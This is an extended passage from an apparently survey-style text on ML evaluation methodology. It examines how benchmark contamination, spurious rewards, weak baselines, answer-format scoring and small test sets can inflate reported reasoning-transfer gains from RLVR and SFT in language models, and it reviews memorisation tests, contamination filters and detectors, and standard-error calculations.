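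Transfer can be harder to see when a model forgets leaked test questions. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), SFT on the MATH training questions could help or hurt performance on a leaked MATH test, depending on how contaminated the pretraining data was. The same SFT improved the models' predictions on rewritten problems they had never seen in 14 of 17 conditions. Some models therefore got better at the subject while getting worse on the leaked test.

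### Completing a question from its first part

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a benchmark question and let them continue. Given the opening of a MATH-500 question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question about divisors.

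The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the question exactly, given the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

From the same partial questions on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. These results are very hard to explain without memorisation, because skill at maths alone doesn't let a model work out the missing part of a question.

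The completion rate depends on where each question is cut off. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed 10.0%, although neither can have seen that exam. AIME questions often end with a stock phrase that a model can guess. Showing only the first 60% of each question avoids most of this problem.

A low completion rate doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, since a model may have learned from a reworded copy without being able to recite the original. But the test takes little compute and needs only the model's outputs, and researchers can use it to rule out a benchmark before a study begins. Wu, Zhang and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in the Qwen3 family, which many later transfer studies use.

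Memorisation of MATH-500 also affects studies that use it to test models trained on code or puzzles. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found that training on almost any domain raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Base. That model can reproduce about a fifth of the test from partial questions, so part of the apparent transfer may be recall.

### Rewards that carry no information

The most surprising evidence about recall comes from experiments in which the reward had nothing to do with being right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by the following amounts:

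| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the uninformative rewards, and some got worse. The Qwen gains also shrank on newer questions. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, score changes from all but the correct rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points.

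Part of the MATH-500 gain may reflect a starting score that was too low, a problem that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found in several papers of this kind. The rest still needs an explanation, because a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct.

Random rewards can make whatever a model already tends to write even more likely. One explanation is that the training algorithm limits how far each update can change a token's probability, typically to within 20% of the old value. If a token drifts past a limit under random rewards, the average push is back towards the old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can drift past either limit (0.4 or 0.6), so the pushes roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, but it can't pass its upper limit of 1.02 because no probability can exceed 1, so the pushes only raise its probability.

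Shao and colleagues and Wu, Zhang and colleagues both accept this mechanism, but disagree about what it amplifies in Qwen.

### Memorised answers or useful habits?

Shao and colleagues think the training strengthens useful habits from pretraining. Their main example is writing Python as part of a solution without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it.

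Using code more often can't explain the whole gain. If the model had switched to code in every answer, and its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. Even that estimate is probably too high, because the model may have used code mainly on questions that suited it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the training mainly brings out memorised answers. To test this, they built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them. A five-step example is

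45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² ≈ 8586.0004

No model can have memorised the answers, because the problems did not exist when its developers trained it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. With accurate rewards, it improved steadily and eventually beat the starting model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, its results were unstable, with slight gains at five steps that faded at ten. With inverted rewards, which favoured the worst answers, its performance collapsed.

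They conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. The experiment supports this less firmly than it seems to, because MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than contamination. Writing Python without running it doesn't help a model work out a long calculation, so Shao and colleagues' explanation also predicts that random rewards would fail on RandomCalculation.

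The accurate reward was also of a different kind. Exact matches to long decimals are so rare that Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. An answer of 8500 to the problem above would earn 0.495, almost half of the maximum, for a rough estimate. The improvement under this reward is real, but one can't compare it directly with the number of correct answers on MATH-500.

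### Model-task alignment

In *Mirage or Method?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues offer a third explanation, which does not require contamination. They argue that weak or misleading rewards work when the model is already good at the task, which they call *model-task alignment* and measure by pass@k before training. Their key test is the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to require little prior knowledge. The Operation questions define new arithmetic operations, and neither of their two models could complete any of these questions from a partial prompt.

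They trained on maths problems for the maths tests and on SynLogic, a set of generated logic puzzles, for the others:

| Model and test | Start | Correct reward | Random reward | Wrong-answer reward | Format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | |
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| KOR-Bench Counterfactual | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
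| SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | | | | | |
| MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| KOR-Bench Counterfactual | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 85.6 |

Random rewards raised Qwen's Operation score by 26 points without any sign of contamination, and even Llama gained about 9. This is good evidence that such gains don't require contamination.

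The evidence that alignment fully explains the results is weaker. If it did, wrong-answer rewards should also have helped both models on the Counterfactual questions, which Wu, Wang and colleagues class as well aligned, but these rewards lowered both scores. Llama's gains on Operation were almost identical under random, wrong-answer and format rewards, which could mean that any training taught it to present its answers better. Contamination also affects pass@k, the measure of alignment, because memorised answers raise it.

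*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The effect depended sharply on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Because the training contained no real questions to learn from or remember, it can only have changed how readily the model used something it already had, which could include memorised test answers.

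*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) also argues that random rewards can help without contamination. An earlier version defends its experiments by saying that the training problems are absent from the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't answer Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who are concerned about the test questions. A review of the debate, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), considers the cause unresolved because the experiments use different prompts, algorithms and models.

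Most plausibly, random rewards amplify whatever a model already does readily, including reciting answers it has memorised. Memorisation probably explains a good part of the gains on MATH-500, but not those on Operation.

For transfer studies, the Operation result matters more than the dispute about its cause. The models had trained on SynLogic puzzles, so their gains on Operation were transfer gains, but nearly half of Qwen's 55-point gain also appeared when the rewards contained no information. In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend training an extra copy of the model with spurious rewards as a control. The difference between the control and the copy trained on correct rewards, 29 points for Qwen on Operation, is a better estimate of what the model learned from being told which answers were right. However, training the control can also lower scores. Random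 rewards lowered Qwen's score on BBH, another reasoning benchmark, by 12.5 points, so a study should also report the comparison with the starting model.

### Leaks through the reinforcement-learning data

Contamination can also enter during RLVR itself, in which case it adds directly to the measured gain.

The clearest known case involves Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data for its Instruct version. The developers had reported ZebraLogic as one of their benchmarks and have since fixed the error. The overlap was found only because the data was public, so Olmo 3 is not necessarily more contaminated than models with secret data.

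Training data and benchmarks often overlap in less obvious ways. The GURU collection includes older LiveCodeBench problems in its code domain and ARC-AGI puzzles in its logic domain. For a model trained on GURU, newer LiveCodeBench problems, chosen by contest date, and unused ARC-AGI puzzles can still be held-out tests, but not out-of-domain ones.

Science questions may also be contaminated. WebInstruct-Verified, a popular source of RLVR problems outside maths, consists of questions and answers collected from the web, and a third of MMLU-Pro's questions come from an exercise website. The two datasets may share a source, though that alone wouldn't prove that they share any questions. Anyone who trains on WebInstruct-Verified should search it for MMLU-Pro questions before using MMLU-Pro to measure transfer.

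It is unclear how much a leak during RLVR raises scores. Wang, Li and colleagues added benchmark questions to the RLVR data of models whose SFT data was clean. The average score was 0.8 points lower for Qwen and 2.2 points higher for Llama than with clean RLVR. Putting the questions and worked solutions in the SFT data added 8.8 points for Qwen and 7.4 for Llama. The smaller effect of the RLVR leak fits the earlier finding that RLVR on a benchmark's test questions helped barely more than RLVR on its training questions.

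*From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a larger effect. After RLVR on part of MATH-500, Qwen2-7B scored 17.0% on the questions it had trained on and 8.8% on the rest, a gap of 8.2 points. Before training, the gap was 0.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the new gap is 0.8 to 15.9 points, so the effect could be trivial or substantial. These experiments were also short, and longer training gives a model more chances to memorise.

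### What filters catch and miss

Developers usually search their training data for benchmark questions and delete the matches. The standard method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. It produces false positives because unrelated problems share stock wording. For example, hundreds of contest problems share a run of eight words with "Find the number of ordered pairs of positive integers."

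*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter meant to reduce this problem. It looks for matches of eight tokens, gives rare sequences more weight than common ones, and requires a closer match for short questions. The developers searched for matches to 208 benchmarks but removed them only for the 18 on which they report results. Researchers who use any of the other 190 to test transfer in these models can't assume that the data is clean.

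No dataset in the study had matches to benchmark questions in more than 0.026% of its documents. In a dataset of ten million documents, however, that rate would mean 2,600 matches, enough to cover several benchmarks completely. The share of benchmark questions with a match would be more useful than the share of documents.

The bigger weakness of n-gram filters is that they miss reworded text. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 data for *semantic duplicates*, training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. For instance, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens nested lists, and the training data contains a different program for the same task. The researchers found such duplicates for every MBPP question and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems.

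They then applied several developers' published filters to these duplicates. The best filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The definition of a duplicate here is broad because it includes training problems that are more general than the test question, and finding only rewordings would be easier. Even so, removing all 13-gram matches is a weak guarantee that no duplicates remain.

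Translation creates the same problem. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large multilingual dataset, warns that text filters can miss translated test questions that still inflate scores. In a controlled comparison, removing the matches a filter found made no consistent difference to the results. This suggests that the matches a filter finds may not be the ones that affect scores most.

Embedding filters are meant to catch reworded problems by comparing meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. But two problems can be about the same thing without having the same solution. Most of the closest matches for ZebraLogic, apart from exact copies, were much easier zebra puzzles. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, between 60% and 85% were duplicates. A filter that removes only the most similar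 texts therefore misses many duplicates, and lowering its threshold to catch them also deletes a lot of harmless text.

When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR, its MuSR score barely changed. But when they replaced 5% of a fine-tuning set with semantic duplicates of half the MuSR questions, scores on the other half were 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data. The set contained four duplicates of each duplicated question per 10,000 examples, about the rate they had estimated for MBPP in the Olmo 3 data.

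A language model can judge candidate pairs more accurately than a similarity threshold can. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that people considered different. However, it missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training example covered only part of the test problem or a more general version of it. Checking every pair this way would also take too much computation, so the judge checks only those that an embedding search has selected.

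### Detectors after reinforcement learning

When the training data is secret, researchers can try to detect contamination by examining the model. Many detectors rely on *likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns to a text, because models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random question from the training data higher than a random unseen one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

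Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten contamination detectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after contaminated SFT, and again after a short period of RLVR on clean problems. The three best detectors that need only the model itself had an average AUROC of 73% before RLVR and 58% after it. The strongest method, LiRA, which also needs data similar to the model's training set, fell from 89% to 80%. After 156 steps, some detectors were close to chance.

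Contamination still inflated scores after RLVR. Wang, Li and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare a contaminated model after RLVR with a clean model that had no RLVR. The difference is 5.0 points when both models have had the same RLVR, which is still larger than many published transfer gains.

RLVR probably makes leaked questions harder to detect because it limits how far each update can change a token's probability. Without this limit, RLVR reduced the AUROC of one likelihood detector by only 2 points instead of 14. With the limit, training makes correct answers to unseen questions about as predictable as answers to leaked ones, which removes the difference the detector relies on.

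Contamination was even harder to detect when it came at the end of training. Extra SFT on benchmark questions raised the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 48.4% to 60.1%, but most detectors did little better than chance. A developer could inflate a finished reasoning model's scores this way and leave almost no evidence that these methods can detect.

Newer detectors target leaks in the RLVR data. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one called Self-Critique. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, looked inside the model instead of at its outputs. They remove a key piece of information from a question and measure how much the model's internal numbers change, compared with similar questions. A memorised question should produce an unusually large change. They tested three released models, each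 on 30 problems from its own RLVR data and 30 from AIME 2026:

| Model | LaRA, AUROC | LaRA, share of leaks found | Self-Critique, AUROC | Self-Critique, share of leaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 80 | 46 | 44 | 0 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 63 | 19 | 70 | 27 |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 54 | 4 | 42 | 3 |

The share of leaks found is measured at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen questions. Even in the best case, LaRA missed more than half of the leaked questions, and on the Olmo model it was no better than guessing. With 30 questions in each group, the result for Eurus could also be due to chance.

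The test is also flawed because the two groups differ in more than whether the model trained on them. The unseen questions all come from one new contest, while the others are older olympiad-level problems that may also have been in the pretraining data. A detector could succeed by telling old problems from new ones. LaRA also needs access to the model's internals and a set of questions known to be clean, so it can't check a model that is available only through a company's website.

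### Protections that can be trusted

A benchmark is unsuitable if a model can complete half its questions from memory. But a benchmark may have leaked even if no filter or detector finds a problem, so these tools are useful only for rejecting benchmarks. The most dependable protections make it impossible for the model to have seen the questions.

Evaluators can use questions published after the release of both the starting model and the trained one. This is safer than relying on a stated pretraining cut-off date, which may not cover SFT or RLVR data added later. Qwen's completion rate fell from 54.6% on MATH-500 to zero on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which shows how much difference newer questions make.

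A program can generate new problems after training has finished, as RandomCalculation does. This prevents a model from recalling specific answers, though the type of problem may still be familiar.

**Private questions.** An evaluator can write questions and never publish them, which is often the only practical choice for law, medicine or finance. This protects against contamination only while the questions stay secret, and sending them to a company's model gives that company a copy. Most transfer studies can avoid this risk because they use small open models that researchers can run on their own computers. However, outsiders can't inspect a private test, so they have to trust that its questions are sound and aren't reworded versions of public ones.

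Researchers may still need older public benchmarks to compare their results with earlier work. If so, they can run the partial-question test on the starting model, repeat the experiment with a second model family, and train a copy with random rewards. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend a second benchmark from the same domain on which the model scores well above chance. If a gain appears on the old benchmark but not on the second one, or appears just as strongly with random rewards, it is poor evidence that reasoning has transferred.

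## How weak baselines, answer formats and small test sets mislead

Anything that lowers the starting model's score makes a transfer gain look larger. Even on a benchmark that never leaked, that score can be too low if the evaluator's settings don't suit the model or the scorer marks its correct answers wrong. On a small test, a few lucky answers can also produce a gain. Several teams have re-run or re-scored other people's models to measure these effects, and many of the published gains shrank or disappeared.

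### Seven papers with low starting scores

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers with those in Qwen's official releases and in the standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the starting model did when properly evaluated.

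The table shows the effect on MATH-500 scores in two of the papers. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct and uninformative rewards. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem. The corrected starting scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

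| Training | Reported start | Corrected start | After training | Reported gain | Gain over corrected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct rewards | 49 | 64 | 78 | +29 | +14 |
| 7B, random rewards | 49 | 64 | 70 | +21 | +6 |
| 7B, reward for any answer in a box | 49 | 64 | 63 | +14 | −1 |
| 1.5B, one maths problem | 36 | 52 | 74 | +38 | +22 |

The gain from rewarding any boxed answer disappears, as does most of the gain from random rewards. Training on one problem still helps a good deal, though its average gain across six maths benchmarks falls from 18.1 points to 10.7.

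However, the corrected gains are probably too low, because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not re-run the trained models. A better evaluation might have raised those models' scores too, so the true gain probably lies between the last two columns. Anyone with the trained models or their individual answers could settle this, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release both.

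The corrected starting scores also vary in reliability. The 64% for the 7B model agrees with the Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo papers, which report 64.8% and 63.6%. The 52% for the 1.5B model is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarises the findings on the other five papers. In one, which rewarded a model for being confident, the starting model had not followed the required answer format on GSM8K. With the usual boxed format, it scored higher than the trained model. Another method, Intuitor, did not beat the official score that the starting model achieved with worked examples in the prompt. In the remaining three, the starting scores were low or the evaluators had used a temperature poorly suited to Qwen models. The summary is not reliable on every detail. It attributes the low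 starting score in the one-problem paper to a temperature of 0.1, but Wang, Yang and colleagues describe using Qwen's own evaluation code, with a temperature of 0 for MATH-500.

Both teams in the table have since written about the issue. Wang, Yang and colleagues say that much of the improvement from training, whether on one problem or the full set, may come from correcting the starting model's format, although some problems produce gains beyond that. Shao and colleagues tried several prompts and found that their results held up. They also found that the starting score depends heavily on the prompt.

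### Prompts, examples and temperature

In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues added Latin filler text to the prompt for each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher than with Qwen's default prompt, and higher than with any of the other published prompts they tried. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. Neither change involved training, yet both gains are about as large as many that papers attribute to RLVR.

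Worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) help a pretrained model because it can copy their layout. An RLVR-trained model has already learned the layout and needs examples less, so comparing the two without examples favours the trained model. Chandak and colleagues accept that giving examples only to the pretrained model isn't entirely fair either, but they argue that if RLVR improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training.

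Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0 the model always takes the most likely word, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine models, and accuracy changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely words, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. RLVR tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, so a high temperature may lower the trained model's accuracy less than the starting model's.

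As a remedy, Tu and colleagues recommend using the same sampling settings for both models, while Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding each model's best settings. Identical settings are easier to check, but they can suit one model better than the other. For a claim about reasoning, tuning each model separately is safer, provided the evaluator chooses the settings using questions outside the test and spends equal effort on both models.

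The limit on answer length can also distort scores. Published evaluations of maths models have used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that tight limits lower scores, most of all on long problems. A pretrained model often keeps writing after it has answered, and RLVR can train it to stop, so a tight limit can create a false gain as well as the kind of false loss described for ZebraLogic. Evaluators can avoid both by raising the limit until few answers reach it.

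### The same answers with two scorers

Even with good settings, a scorer can misread the output. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this matters outside maths. One of the tests was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles). On a question about a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version of the same model after RLVR on maths put the letter B in a box. Both answers were correct, but a scorer that reads only boxed answers gives credit only to the second.

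Lyu scored the same stored answers twice, first with answer-reading programs copied from public code and then with one program that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text. The difference between the two gains is the format gain:

format gain = gain with the public scorer − gain with the common scorer

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with a scorer that accepts only boxed answers and 9.8 points with the common scorer, so 20.8 points of the larger gain came from answer format.

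Lyu repeated this with four pairs of starting and trained models of about 7 billion parameters, on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public scorers and 4.0 with the common scorer, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. The trained models boxed their answers more often, which explains the difference. Among answers that the common scorer could read, 58% of the trained models' included a box, compared with 27% of the starting models'. On maths questions, where both kinds of model boxed nearly everything, scorers that read boxes showed almost no format gain.

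The result held up in three checks. The format share was 77% when language models, rather than Lyu's program, read the answers, and 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowered it to 75%.

The 82% doesn't apply to every published result, though. Lyu applied some scorers to benchmarks that the scorers' developers don't use them for, and did not reproduce the figures in the original papers. A scorer that also looks for letters in the text showed much less format gain. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, because the starting model already boxed its answers when asked. Still, when different public scorers graded identical answers, the largest and smallest gains typically differed by 15 points.

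The check needs only the saved answers and an ordinary computer. It would be useful for results such as that of Wang, Yang and colleagues, who found that training a model on one maths problem raised its score on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%.

### When MMLU-Pro's scorer guesses

MMLU-Pro's original scorer, as Wang, Ma and colleagues describe it, searches a model's response first for a phrase such as "answer is (C)" and then for "Answer: C". Unusually, if it finds neither, it picks one of the options at random, which is right about 11% of the time.

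Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 45% of questions both before and after training. The scorer can parse 60% of its answers before training and 98% after, and the answers it can't parse are correct as often as the rest.

| | Readable answers | Score if unreadable answers count as wrong | Score with random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 27.0 | 31.4 |
| Trained model | 98% | 44.1 | 44.3 |
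| Format gain | | +17.1 | +12.9 |

With random guesses, the starting model's score is 0.60 × 45 + 0.40 × 11 = 31.4. The rule removes about a quarter of the format gain in this example but leaves almost 13 points of false transfer.

Answer formats can also make a model's score too low. Maths-trained models usually box their answers, and neither of the two patterns MMLU-Pro uses to extract answers checks for a box. If training lowered the share of answers that could be extracted from 98% to 60%, the model would appear to lose 12.9 points. The five worked examples in the standard MMLU-Pro prompt reduce this risk by showing the expected phrase.

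Replacing unreadable answers with random guesses also hides the problem, because a model with no readable answers still scores about 11%, which looks like a real failure to answer the questions correctly. A score clearly below that suggests a different scoring rule. The 9.2% starting score in Hou and colleagues' experiment probably means that their scorer counted unreadable answers as wrong. Random guesses also add noise in subjects with few questions. With 40% of answers unreadable, guessing alone gives the history score a standard error of about one point.

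A study can show all this by reporting the share of unreadable answers for both models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) reported it in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* for models they had trained to reason in Greek. RLVR cut the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%, while training with random rewards left it unchanged. In another of their models, maths accuracy seemed to drop from 90.7% to 74.6% after SFT, but it was 92.2% among answers that had the final line. The 92.2% may be too high, since a model may omit the final line more often on hard questions. Lyu's common scorer avoids this bias by keeping every question and marking unreadable answers wrong for both models.

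A related problem affects tests on which a model may decline to answer. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492 questions in a factual test set, while a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning skipped only 63. On the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same (17.4% and 17.1%). The reasoning model would still get a higher overall score, but only because it guessed more often.

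### Re-running released models

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters and found that AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion one. These scores were averages over several random seeds, so luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Different hardware can round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a word and then the rest of the solution. Changing the evaluation software made no difference for one model but lowered another's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

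Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests such as AIME, because averages over fewer runs were unstable. They then re-ran many released models this way, and Tu and colleagues did the same with 32 runs per model. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for three models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 28.7% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation.

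| Model | Reported | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |

Open-RS3's apparent gain of 18 points shrank to one or two in both re-runs. DeepScaleR kept a gain of 8 to 10, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it was the only model trained from this starting point to improve significantly across their benchmarks. Tu and colleagues, however, measured one of Nvidia's models at 85.7% on AMC 2023, higher than the 79.3% its developers had reported.

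RLVR did better when it started from pretrained models, even when starting scores were measured properly. Oat-Zero-7B, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, up from 64.3%, and 34.4% on Minerva, another maths set, up from 17.3%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored slightly higher than Oat-Zero-7B on both.

### From AIME 2024 to AIME 2025

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many RL-trained models improved much less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Comparing gains is fairer than comparing scores, because the 2025 exam was harder for the starting models too. These gains come from their results:

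| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning** | | | |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | +10.7 | +4.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| **SFT** | | | |
| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +6.7 | +13.7 |
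| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning overfits easily and that SFT generalises better, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepScaleR kept nearly all of their gains, while the two models that lost theirs both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model had apparently memorised part of AIME 2024, so contamination may explain some of the drop. LIMR's 10-point gain also amounts to only three questions.

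Huan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about SFT and RLVR, but they tested whether maths gains carry over to other subjects, while Hochlehnert and colleagues tested whether they carry over to newer maths exams. A model that imitates a stronger model's solutions could easily do well on newer maths exams and badly in other subjects. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, RLVR and SFT with thinking text raised the AIME 2025 score by almost the same amount, and the two models differed mainly outside maths.

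Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparison is also not controlled. The SFT models were trained on solutions by much stronger models, started from an instruction-tuned model, and could generate up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 4,096 for models based on Qwen2.5-Math. The SFT group also includes Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which was trained with RLVR. The results show that good SFT data can produce lasting maths gains, but they provide little evidence about transfer to law or medicine.

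### The standard error of a score

A benchmark contains a sample of the questions that its developers could have written, and another sample of equal quality would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error when questions are marked right or wrong:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The true score should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time. For a model that scores 50%, the errors in percentage points are:

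| Questions | Example | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME | 9.1 | ±17.9 |
| 198 | GPQA-Diamond | 3.6 | ±7.0 |
| 1,000 | ZebraLogic | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 12,032 | MMLU-Pro | 0.5 | ±0.9 |

The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. (The margin for 30 questions is only approximate.)

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is false when several share a passage. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in only 588 related groups, where the true standard error was three times the formula's estimate. Any legal or financial test that asks several questions about one document would need the same correction for grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors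 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations, including the one for grouped questions.

### Why repeated runs do not add questions

Repeated runs remove only part of this error, and Miller shows how much by splitting the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

standard error = √((V + W/K) / n)

V measures how much the model's chance of success varies from one question to another, W measures how much its answers to the same question vary, and K is the number of runs. More runs shrink W/K towards zero but do not change V.

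In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. For a 30-question exam:

| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 30 questions, 1 run | 9.1 |
| 30 questions, 10 runs | 5.8 |
| 30 questions, 64 runs | 5.4 |
| 30 questions, unlimited runs | 5.3 |
| 300 different questions, 1 run | 2.9 |

Ten runs are worthwhile, but running a model 10 times on 30 questions is no substitute for testing it on 300, and going from 10 runs to 64 barely helps. The spread between runs that many papers report after "±" reflects only W. It measures how much the score would change if the model took the same exam again, not how the model would do on another one.

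Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem either. It makes the answers nearly repeatable, but a question the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right or always wrong. In Miller's example, this triples V from 1/12 to 1/4, which puts the standard error back at 9.1 points no matter how many times one repeats the run.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

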